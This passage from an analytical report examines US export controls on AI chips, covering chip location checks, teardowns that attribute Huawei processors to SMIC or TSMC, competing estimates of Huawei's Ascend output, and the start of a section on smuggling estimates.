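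One clause in the March version could matter a good deal in court. It would require the Commerce Department to write a rule under which it must be notified of any chip whose security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been diverted. There would then be a record of each failure. A company that received such warnings about a customer and kept selling to it would struggle to deny that it knew of a high probability of diversion.

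### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The working H100 prototype is better evidence of the basic method's feasibility than his recollection, but it doesn't show that the method would work against determined smugglers.

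Owners may also worry about privacy, because the location of a large group of chips can be a commercial secret. A single timed reply reveals only a rough distance and nothing about the work the chip is doing, and Avellar and Grunewald class the method as non-invasive. The proposed register of chips and owners seems more sensitive to me, because anyone who broke into it could see who has the world's AI hardware and where it is.

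Nvidia has argued that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would help hackers. A location check needs neither, since the chip only has to sign a number and return it. But it does need a new channel for outsiders to send messages to the chip, and any such channel may contain bugs. Ansari argues that such hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, because no design can make interference impossible. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. Traces may be enough for investigators, because evidence that someone disabled a location check would help to prove intent.

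Chinese officials object to both the technology and the legislation. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A year later, Beijing said the plan to add three chip measures to the defence bill threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

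Chinese companies with licensed chips may reasonably object to hardware that has to communicate with American servers, even if the check would only confirm that the chips are in China. Tracking also gives Beijing another argument for telling companies to buy Chinese chips. The objection is much weaker for smuggled chips, because their owners have no right to them under US law.

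## Taking chips apart to find who made them

When Huawei starts selling an advanced processor of its own, investigators first have to find out which factory made it. Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, designs processors but has relied on foundries to make them. SMIC, the most likely manufacturer, has published no roadmap for its newest processes. Most of the public evidence comes from commercial laboratories that take the product apart, a process the industry calls a teardown.

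### How a teardown works

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a chip teardown in unusual detail. The authors' employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. The laboratory got several versions of the phone because a company can use different suppliers in each. It then removed the processor package from the circuit board.

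In these phones the memory sits on top of the processor, so it comes off first. From the manufacturers' markings, the laboratory identified Samsung memory in one phone and memory from CXMT, a Chinese company, in another. The CXMT package was sealed in week 45 of 2025, but the silicon inside may be much older.

The laboratory then photographs the bare die and compares its layout with those of earlier chips. The die may also have an identifier, such as the "Hi36A0 GFCV120" that appears in TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*. An identifier like this shows who designed the chip but doesn't prove who manufactured it, because a designer can have two foundries make much the same chip.

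To identify the foundry, technicians cut very thin slices through the die and use an electron microscope to measure the distances between features, such as the gate pitch, which is the distance between the switches of neighbouring transistors. They compare the results with those from a chip whose maker is known. SemiAnalysis used a cheap MediaTek phone processor made on TSMC's N6 process. The table compares N6 with SMIC's second and third 7 nm-class processes, N+2 and N+3. Some of the figures are calculated from percentages that Ahmad and Wagner give.

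| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell, the basic block of the layout | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest layer of wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of the second layer of wires | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |

The second layer of wires distinguishes SMIC's N+3 process from TSMC's N6, which gate pitch alone would not do. N+3 has three wires over every two gates, while N6 has one wire per gate. But TSMC has used the three-to-two ratio on other processes, so a laboratory has to match the whole set of measurements.

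One of SemiAnalysis's cuts missed the graphics unit and landed in an adjacent block of memory. The pattern of transistors looked odd, and a chemical analysis revealed the mistake. Ahmad and Wagner also warn that their measurements come from a handful of cuts and that the absolute numbers are approximate.

A teardown is much weaker evidence of which machines the factory used. The most advanced chip factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The controls have kept EUV machines out of China, so SMIC has to expose the wafer repeatedly with older deep ultraviolet machines. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning in their images, but they declined to assign any layer to EUV, even on the TSMC chip, whose process does use it. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the lithography used at each layer,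 which could narrow down the type of machine but not when it was sold.

### The Kirin 9000S in the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023. TSMC had made Huawei's previous flagship processor, the Kirin 9000, until US rules stopped it in September 2020, so the new phone's processor could have come from old stock.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that sells teardown reports, tested the phone in about a day. The new die, the Kirin 9000S, measured 107 square millimetres, only 2 per cent more than the Kirin 9000, so size alone could not rule out that it was a leftover Kirin 9000. But the Kirin 9000 was a 5 nm chip, and the new die's gate, fin and wire pitches were larger than on any 5 nm process TechInsights had seen. They were also too small for SMIC's older 14 nm process. TechInsights concluded that the chip had 7 nm features and that SMIC had made it on its N+2 process.

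The measurements are strong evidence that the chip did not come from old Kirin 9000 stock. TechInsights attributed it to SMIC based on "various identifying features on the die", which its public statement doesn't list. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, from a second laboratory, made the same attribution using X-ray scans, electron microscopy and an analysis of the materials. It would be surprising if both laboratories were wrong.

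The allegation is that SMIC supplied Huawei unlawfully. Huawei was on the Entity List and SMIC had plenty of American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule may have required SMIC to get a US licence for the deliveries. Two of the four facts that a teardown leaves open are fairly easy to establish here. SMIC must have delivered the chips after the 2020 rule, because it was only beginning to ship its first 7 nm-class chips in about 2022, and it presumably knew who its customer was. BIS would still have to show that SMIC used American equipment or technology on this production line and that no licence covered the sale. It can check its own files for a licence, but the equipment records are in China.

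### Whether SMIC broke the rules

Rubio (2023), then a senator, was one of two Republican lawmakers who pressed the Commerce Department over SMIC. He wanted it to revoke every licence for Huawei, tighten the restrictions on SMIC, and stop SMIC from buying foreign equipment that incorporated American technology. The last request suggests that SMIC could still buy some of this equipment lawfully. Two weeks after the launch, Rubio still accepted that Huawei and SMIC might have used "stockpiled or smuggled foreign chips" or an old, uneconomical process.

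McCaul (2024), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further and called SMIC's 7 nm chips "a smoking gun". BIS normally refused licences for SMIC South, the company's most advanced plant. If everyone had obeyed the licences, he argued, SMIC South would have lacked the American tools and parts to make such chips. He also suggested that the rules might have failed because BIS could refuse a machine to SMIC South but approve the same machine for another SMIC building, even though a "wafer bridge" carried wafers between the two.

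This is a good reason to inspect the buildings, as McCaul also demanded, but it doesn't prove a violation. SMIC could have acquired the machines lawfully, and McCaul himself wrote that BIS had probably approved enough licences for it to stockpile what it needed. The violation would be using the licensed machines to make SMIC South's chips. With a wafer bridge, SMIC could do that without moving the machines, so the case might depend on the exact conditions in each licence. McCaul's letter also cites forecasts of SMIC's output of Ascend AI processors, though TechInsights had just found a TSMC die in one of those processors.

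Officials said much less. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called reports of the Huawei chip "incredibly disturbing" but declined to discuss any investigation, according to Lim's *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone* (2023). She had already told Congress that she had no evidence that China could make 7nm chips "at scale", according to van Gerven's *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*. Van Gerven wrote that SMIC had "possibly evaded" the sanctions, and the public evidence supported little more than that.

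The US has not publicly charged or penalized SMIC over allegations that it made Huawei's chips unlawfully. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration in a joint statement. These were smuggling cases, so SMIC's absence from the count proves little.

BIS has punished other suppliers to Huawei. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over hard drives, and Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) describes four years of sensor and software shipments by Bosch. Both companies had a lot of US business to lose and settled. SMIC has less reason to settle, and BIS can't get its files. That can't be the whole explanation, because BIS could send SMIC a charging letter and win by default if SMIC didn't reply. BIS may doubt its evidence, want to keep its sources secret or be under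 diplomatic pressure. It may also not want a public argument about the licences it granted.

### TSMC's dies in the Ascend 910B

In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. The 910B is an AI processor, so it matters more to the controls than a phone chip. Observers had thought the die was made in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* had compared photographs of it with those of the original Ascend 910's die, which TSMC made, and attributed the newer chip to SMIC.

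Both attributions could be right for different units. According to SemiAnalysis, quoted by TechPowerUp, SMIC can make the Ascend dies, but the "vast majority" of those in the 910B and its successor, the 910C, came from TSMC. So the product name doesn't show which foundry made a given unit's dies.

TechInsights told TSMC what it had found before publishing, and TSMC notified the Commerce Department, according to The Japan Times (2024). TrendForce's *TSMC Alerts U.S. to Possible AI Chip Violation Involving Huawei’s 910B* (2024) reports instead that TSMC alerted the US after receiving an order for a chip similar to the 910B. In its annual report, TSMC said it had notified the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". TSMC had already made that chip, which fits the teardown account better, though TSMC may also have received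 a suspicious order.

The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who said that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. A foundry is well placed to make such a match because it has the layout of every chip it makes. Even with a match, investigators still need evidence of how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, and Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

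The US government acted before that evidence became public. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm or better to China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List, for which BIS needs only reasonable cause. By April 2025 TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, according to the sources. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so that figure would imply at least $500 million of sales. TSMC said that it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Commerce had taken no public action against TSMC by then, and no charge or settlement has become public since.

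What TSMC knew could affect its liability and the size of any fine. It said in the annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it can find out about the final users of its chips. That is a fair response to the suggestion that it knowingly supplied Huawei, but it doesn't adequately address an argument made by Lennart Heim, a researcher then at the think tank RAND. He argued that TSMC could tell from the design that the chip was for AI and should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. By that argument, the government could have a case without proving that TSMC knew of a link to Huawei.

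The date of each order would then be crucial, because the controls on advanced AI chips for China began in October 2022. TSMC might have lawfully delivered a die to Sophgo before then, even if passing it on to Huawei was illegal. The dates can come from TSMC's production records, since a teardown can't date a die that precisely.

BIS told foundries in January 2025 not to rely on a designer's word and repeated the point in its November 2026 rule, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). These changes may help TSMC a little in a dispute over its old orders, because its lawyers can ask why BIS needed new rules if foundries already had to look past what customers told them.

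### Newer chips and their memory

Teardowns of Huawei's later phones have shown whether their chips were made with a new process. Before the Mate 70 came out in 2024, it was rumoured to have a 6 nm processor, but TechInsights found another 7 nm chip, the Kirin 9020, according to PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70*. A year later, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) attributed the Kirin 9030 to a new process, N+3, but judged that process well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

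3DTested reported that SMIC had developed N+3 with equipment it bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. The measurements can't confirm that, because a wafer doesn't show when the machines that made it were bought. Even if SMIC bought every machine lawfully, it could still have needed a licence to deliver the finished chips to Huawei.

Huawei's own account has the same problem. In September 2026 the company said its latest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, had no US-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). That may be true, but the foreign direct product rule could still cover the chip. An early teardown focused on how Huawei stacks the dies (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*).

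The main recent finding on AI processors concerns Huawei's Ascend 910C. TechInsights took apart several samples and found dies made by TSMC and an older type of high-bandwidth memory, HBM2E, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory came from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news.

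The Korean companies' statements are compatible with the teardown. Huawei could have bought the memory before the cut-off, or another Chinese company could have bought it later and passed it on. BIS didn't impose China-wide controls on HBM sales until December 2024, so in the second case the original sale might have been legal and the transfer to Huawei a violation. Samsung and SK Hynix could probably find out which happened by checking production codes on the parts against their sales records.

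The ordinary memory in the Kirin 9030 is better evidence of recent supply, though it matters less for AI. Ahmad and Wagner identified a Samsung part made on a process that has shipped in volume only since 2022, so it is very unlikely to come from a stockpile Huawei built before the 2020 cut-off. Somebody supplied it later, perhaps under a licence or through a distributor that Samsung did not know about.

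### Samples and laboratories

AI processors are harder to get than Huawei phones, which anyone can buy in a shop. TechInsights (2025) announced that it had "received" a 910C without saying from whom. A court would want a witness who could explain where the sample came from and whether anyone had altered it. The US government has its own samples, according to the SemiAnalysis article that TechPowerUp quotes, so prosecutors might not need to rely on a commercial laboratory.

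The laboratories also have commercial interests. TechInsights publishes its headline findings but charges for most of the measurements behind them, so outsiders have difficulty checking its conclusions. SemiAnalysis used its Kirin 9030 report to advertise its new laboratory and to accuse TechInsights of underinvesting. Their agreement about N+3 is more convincing because SemiAnalysis would have gained a good deal by catching its rival in a mistake.

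Samples may become harder to get. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, the same month Bloomberg reported the 910C findings, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*.

Even when laboratories get samples, they can learn little from them about the rest of Huawei's production. Two 910Cs with memory from two different companies show that Huawei had at least two sources, but not how much memory came from each or whether later units use Chinese parts. A teardown also can't show how many chips a factory makes, because the Kirin 9000S would have looked the same under the microscope however many SMIC had made.

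## Judging whether a chip is being made at scale

On 19 September 2023, about three weeks after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the US had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". She called this "the only good news, if there is any" (Toh, *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*). The hearing, *Review of the CHIPS and Science Act* (2023), was mainly about the law that subsidises American chip factories. In the remarks that Toh reported, Raimondo gave no number of chips and didn't explain what she meant by scale.

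Prosecutors don't need to prove scale, because a single unlicensed delivery can break the rules. Raimondo also treated evasion as a separate question from scale, promising to investigate whenever her department found "credible evidence that any company has gone around our export controls". But officials need to know the scale of production to judge whether the controls are working. Output can also be a clue to evasion. If Huawei sells more AI processors than its lawful supplies of dies and memory would allow, somebody must be supplying the rest.

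### What "at scale" could mean

The most obvious measure is the number of working chips, but what counts as a large number depends on the product. Van Gerven reported that the brokerage Haitong International expected Huawei to release 70 million phones in 2024. At that rate, Huawei would use a million phone processors in about five days. A million large AI dies, packaged in pairs, would make half a million AI processors, enough to fill several of China's biggest AI data centres.

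Raimondo may instead have been thinking of yield, which shows how well a factory has mastered a process. A low yield doesn't necessarily mean low output, because the factory can run more wafers. High costs don't necessarily mean low output either. Rubio suggested at the time that SMIC might be using an uneconomical process, but SMIC is partly state-owned, and a government that badly wants its own chips may keep paying for them.

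The Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023) took Raimondo's "at scale" to mean a scale that would let China keep up with the United States. By that standard, China could make millions of chips and still fall short. Market share is a poor measure of this. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that its Ascend AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei admitted the same month that it could not make enough of them to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Both statements can be true because Washington and Beijing have kept most Nvidia chips out of China.

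Raimondo's statement would have been much more useful with a number in it. If she had said that SMIC was making fewer than 100,000 working 7 nm dies a month, later evidence could have shown whether she was right.

### What the lack of evidence was worth

The *Washington Examiner*'s headline changed Raimondo's "we don't have any evidence" to "cannot". The Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for American manufacturing, stayed closer to her words in *CHIPS Act Guardrails Still Work in Progress, Raimondo Tells House*. It reported that she wasn't yet sure whether Huawei could make the chips at scale, and that the phone could have been a one-off.

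Missing evidence counts against a claim only if it would probably have been found by then had the claim been true. In September 2023, Raimondo would probably have had little evidence of large-scale production even if it was happening. The phone had been on sale for three weeks, and SMIC's production records were in China. The Commerce Department was still trying to learn about the "character and composition" of the chip, according to Reuters' *No evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes* (2023).

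If SMIC had not been making the chip at scale, Huawei might have sold out of the phone and failed to restock it, or gone back to older processors in its next models. An informant might also have produced records showing that SMIC was starting only a few hundred wafers a month.

Huawei kept launching phones with its own Kirin processors. In October 2026 it said it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). That is an average of about 2.7 million a month since the Mate 60 Pro came out. Huawei has an interest in announcing a large number. The total also covers several product lines, from the flagship Mate phones to the cheap Enjoy range, according to 凤凰网's *麒麟归来三年，华为终端发货破亿* (2026), and some of the cheaper devices may use chips from older processes. But even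 if only a quarter of the products had 7 nm-class chips, SMIC would have made 25 million of them, which is still large-scale production.

Raimondo was describing the evidence she had, so these shipments don't show that her statement was false, though anyone who took it as a forecast was badly misled.

### Estimating output from wafers

For AI processors there is no equivalent of Huawei's phone total, so analysts estimate output from what they know about the factories. The basic calculation is:

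packages = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of finished packages that work after the factory has joined the dies and memory together. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, engineers commonly approximate the number of dies like this:

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*)

The term before the minus sign divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The term after it removes the incomplete dies around the edge, which exist because wafers are round and dies are rectangular.

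The formula gives about 90 dies per standard 300 mm wafer if each die is 600 mm², a realistic size for an AI processor. If each package holds two dies and packaging never fails, 200,000 packages need 400,000 working dies. At a 40 per cent yield, each wafer provides 36 working dies, so the factory needs about 11,000 wafers. At 20 per cent, it needs about 22,000.

Analysts rarely know the yield, which is lower for larger dies because they are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that if 70 per cent of the 137 mm² dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies working. The table applies that defect density to the approximate die sizes of Huawei's last two AI processors, each of which has two logic dies.

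| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 51 |
| Packages per wafer, if packaging never fails | 7 | 25 |

By this calculation SMIC would get more than three times as many Ascend 950s as 910Cs from the same wafer, which is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. The actual yields may be quite different, because the 70 per cent is Epoch's assumption and chipmakers can often sell a die with a faulty section switched off. Still, an analyst who applied the 910C's yield to the 950 would badly underestimate Huawei's output.

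The number of wafers is uncertain too. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Some of those go to phones. Making 2.7 million phone processors a month would take about 8,000 wafers at the Kirin 9020's size and a 70 per cent yield, which leaves plenty for AI chips if SemiAnalysis is right about the capacity. If estimates of both wafers and yield could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the highest plausible output is 16 times the lowest.

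### Why memory sets the limit

A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* argued that SMIC could produce millions of Ascend chips even with a "paltry" 20 per cent yield. SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity supports this for the logic dies, since a million 910Cs at that yield would need about 125,000 wafers a year, or roughly a fifth of that capacity. But Huawei also needs 128 GB of HBM to finish each 910C.

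Epoch has estimated how many AI chips Huawei's memory stockpile would allow it to make. It estimates that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million 16 GB HBM stacks before the US controls on HBM took effect, and assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. A 910C takes eight stacks and the older 910B takes four. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 610,000 working 910Cs and 300,000 working 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025, and that one package in five failed. That would have used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

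Small changes to the assumptions greatly change the estimate of how many stacks Huawei had left. If Huawei received 70 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have started 2026 with enough for only about 150,000 more 910Cs.

Huawei has partly avoided the limit on memory supply by changing the product. One version of its newest processor, the 950PR, probably uses a slower type of memory that Chinese companies make in large quantities. The other version, the 950DT, has much faster memory. A single figure for "Ascend 950 output" therefore doesn't show how many of the chips need scarce memory.

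### The rival estimates

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, gave the best-known official estimate on 12 June 2025. He told a House subcommittee that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as Colaco quoted him. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000", which presented Kessler's upper limit as a forecast.

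Three months later SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 AI processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Output would then fall to about 300,000 in 2026 unless smuggling or Chinese memory filled the gap, according to a summary of SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). But Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double 910C output in 2026, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

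| Date | Who made the estimate | Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler, quoted by Colaco | US government assessment, method not given | At most 200,000 | None given |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Supply of dies and HBM | 805,000 | About 300,000 if HBM ran short |
| Autumn 2025 | Huawei's plans, relayed by Particle.news | Company targets reported by Bloomberg | About 300,000 910Cs, implied by the planned doubling | About 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend models |
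| 2026 | Epoch AI | Memory supply, added up by source | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2026 | Huawei's expectation, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and cited by Epoch AI | Company forecast of shipments | None given | 1.5 million |

Kessler's figure for 2025 is about a quarter of the two analysts' figures. The most likely explanation is that he was counting only what Chinese factories could make from scratch. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, which it used for much of its production in 2024 and 2025. If Kessler left those out, he and the analysts could both be roughly right.

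But Kessler also said that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China, so his figure sounds like a total for finished products. If so, it was probably much too low. TSMC had told the US government about the suspected diversion of its dies eight months before the hearing, so BIS had reason to include them. A lawmaker who wanted to know how many chips Chinese companies would get needed a number that included the stockpile, regardless of who made the dies.

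Some of the other differences come from counting dies instead of packages. The 1.6 million dies in Huawei's plan would make at most 800,000 two-die processors. SemiAnalysis says the TSMC stockpile could supply 800,000 of the one-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. Anyone who reads "2.9 million dies" as 2.9 million AI processors overstates the stockpile by more than half.

The TSMC figure of 2.9 million dies is also roughly consistent with Huawei's estimated spending. Epoch estimates that Huawei spent about $500 million on TSMC wafers through Sophgo. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers, so the price would be no more than about $14,000 a wafer, which is believable for 7 nm. This doesn't confirm the die count or the spending estimate, but a price of $50,000 a wafer would have shown that one of them was wrong.

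For 2026, Epoch's total is five times SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast, largely because the two describe different supplies of memory. Epoch divides its 1.5 million processors like this:

- 750,000 are 950PRs, which use the slower memory.
- 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM, partly from the stockpile and partly smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026.

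The figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM is fairly close to SemiAnalysis's 300,000. The analysts therefore differ less about what Huawei can make when foreign HBM runs out than they do about the totals.

Epoch and SemiAnalysis agree on 2025, but their estimates may share the same mistakes because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for some of its work on memory. The match between Epoch's 2026 total and the *Wall Street Journal*'s report is stronger evidence, though the report gives a company's forecast of its own shipments, which isn't proof of production.

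Even a correct count of chips can give a misleading impression of scale. Epoch expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI processors as Nvidia in 2026. But Nvidia's are so much faster that Huawei's would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

### From an output estimate to a violation

In Epoch's breakdown, about 230,000 of the processors made in 2026 depend on smuggled memory, counting the 2025 and 2026 supplies. Epoch calculated Huawei's total output by adding up the sources of memory, including smuggling, so subtracting the lawful memory from that total only gives back the smuggling estimate Epoch had already included. The figure would be strong evidence of evasion if analysts had measured Huawei's total output and found that lawful memory couldn't account for it.

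Epoch's evidence for the smuggling comes from the published monthly revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung memory. Epoch treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM and converts it into a quantity of memory at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch rightly calls this speculative. Memory prices have been rising, which could increase a distributor's revenue without any extra shipments. Legitimate demand from other AI companies could also increase revenue.

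Epoch's estimate for Chinese HBM also depends heavily on two assumptions: that the main Chinese manufacturer reaches its planned capacity only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor. Both are reasonable, but together they cut the 2026 estimate by a factor of four. Without them, Chinese HBM would be enough for about 960,000 processors, and Huawei would need much less smuggled memory.

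An output estimate also can't show which of the stockpiled stacks reached Huawei unlawfully, but a good one can help investigators decide which records to look for. If Epoch's figures are roughly right, investigators would have reason to subpoena the distributors' sales ledgers or request them from a foreign government. Unlike the estimate, the ledgers could identify a specific shipment, its date and its buyer.

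### Counting chips in use

Another approach is to look for the chips where companies use them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs. They used the type and size of the units to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

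Three of the four appeared to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning. Cottier and Bye then assumed that the buildings held whichever Ascend chips Huawei had been selling four months before each one opened. On that basis they estimated about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with the computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Their 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

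The images are good evidence that Huawei has a large, working data centre. They are weaker evidence of how many chips it has made, because Cottier and Bye used Epoch's own estimates of Huawei's sales to decide what was in the buildings. The cooling towers would look the same if the buildings held Nvidia chips. Huawei's documents indicate that the site has servers designed for large AI models, which makes Ascend chips likely but doesn't show how many there are.

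Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips for 2025 could still be right, because Horinger's 113,000 would fit within it and Huawei may have sold some of those in 2024 or early 2026. It is more useful to compare Horinger with Epoch's estimate that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger accounts for less than a tenth of that total, so analysts would have to find many more sites to confirm it. Cottier and Bye searched widely and named two other Chinese data centres that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

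The newest evidence comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which said on 1 December 2026 that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial traffic from users of its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) identifies the hardware as the 950DT, the version with fast memory. In two hours of operation for which DeepSeek published results, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and each user's answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

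This is good evidence that the 950DT exists outside Huawei's laboratories and works well enough for a commercial service, but it is almost no help in estimating how many have been made. DeepSeek gave the speed of each answer but not the number of chips, and a few hundred chips could answer as fast as 50,000 if they served fewer people. To estimate the number of chips, an analyst would need the total traffic and the share that each chip handled.

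DeepSeek's next data centre could be a better test. The company plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the site fills up early in 2027 while other customers also receive large deliveries, Epoch's estimate is probably too low. If it stays half empty, the shortage of memory is probably as serious as Epoch thinks.

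### Who gains from high or low estimates

Supporters of tighter controls have used both high and low estimates of Chinese chip output. The speaker on ChinaTalk who predicted millions of Ascend chips wanted the US to stop selling advanced equipment to Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses a low estimate to argue that Nvidia's H200 should not be sold to China, because imports would add a great deal to what China can make itself.

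The think tank's argument is sound, but on Epoch's figures one of its claims could hold only for processors with Chinese HBM. The claim is that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's output in 2026 provides about 200 times as much computing power as those processors, but only about 25 times as much as all Ascend processors, so a hundredfold increase across all of them would take Huawei to about four times Nvidia's current output.

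BIS officials have mixed incentives. A low estimate suggests that their controls work, while a growing threat helps them ask for money. Kessler gave his figure at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the agency's budget, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), where he also warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security". He may well have believed both. But without his method, nobody outside the government can tell whether the 200,000 was a careful estimate of Chinese production or an incomplete count of Huawei's supply.

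Nvidia would benefit from a high estimate of Huawei's production, because it could argue that the controls cut its sales without stopping its rival. Huawei also has reason to talk up its production, since customers won't rewrite their software for a chip they may not be able to buy. That makes its admission of a shortage more credible, although admitting a shortage is also a way to advertise demand.

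DeepSeek also has a strong interest in making the Ascend 950 look like a success. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that Huawei needs a leading AI company to prove that its chips work, while DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere. DeepSeek has released the code it uses to run its model on the chips, so other owners of the hardware can check the speeds but not the number of chips.

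## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Nobody has a count of the chips that reach China illegally, because investigators find only some of the shipments. Researchers estimate the total from court cases, advertisements, purchase contracts and customs records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the 8-bit computing power of one Nvidia H100, so an A100 counts as about a third of one and a newer B200 as more than one. The central figure is about three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported lawfully before April 2025.

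### Adding up known cases

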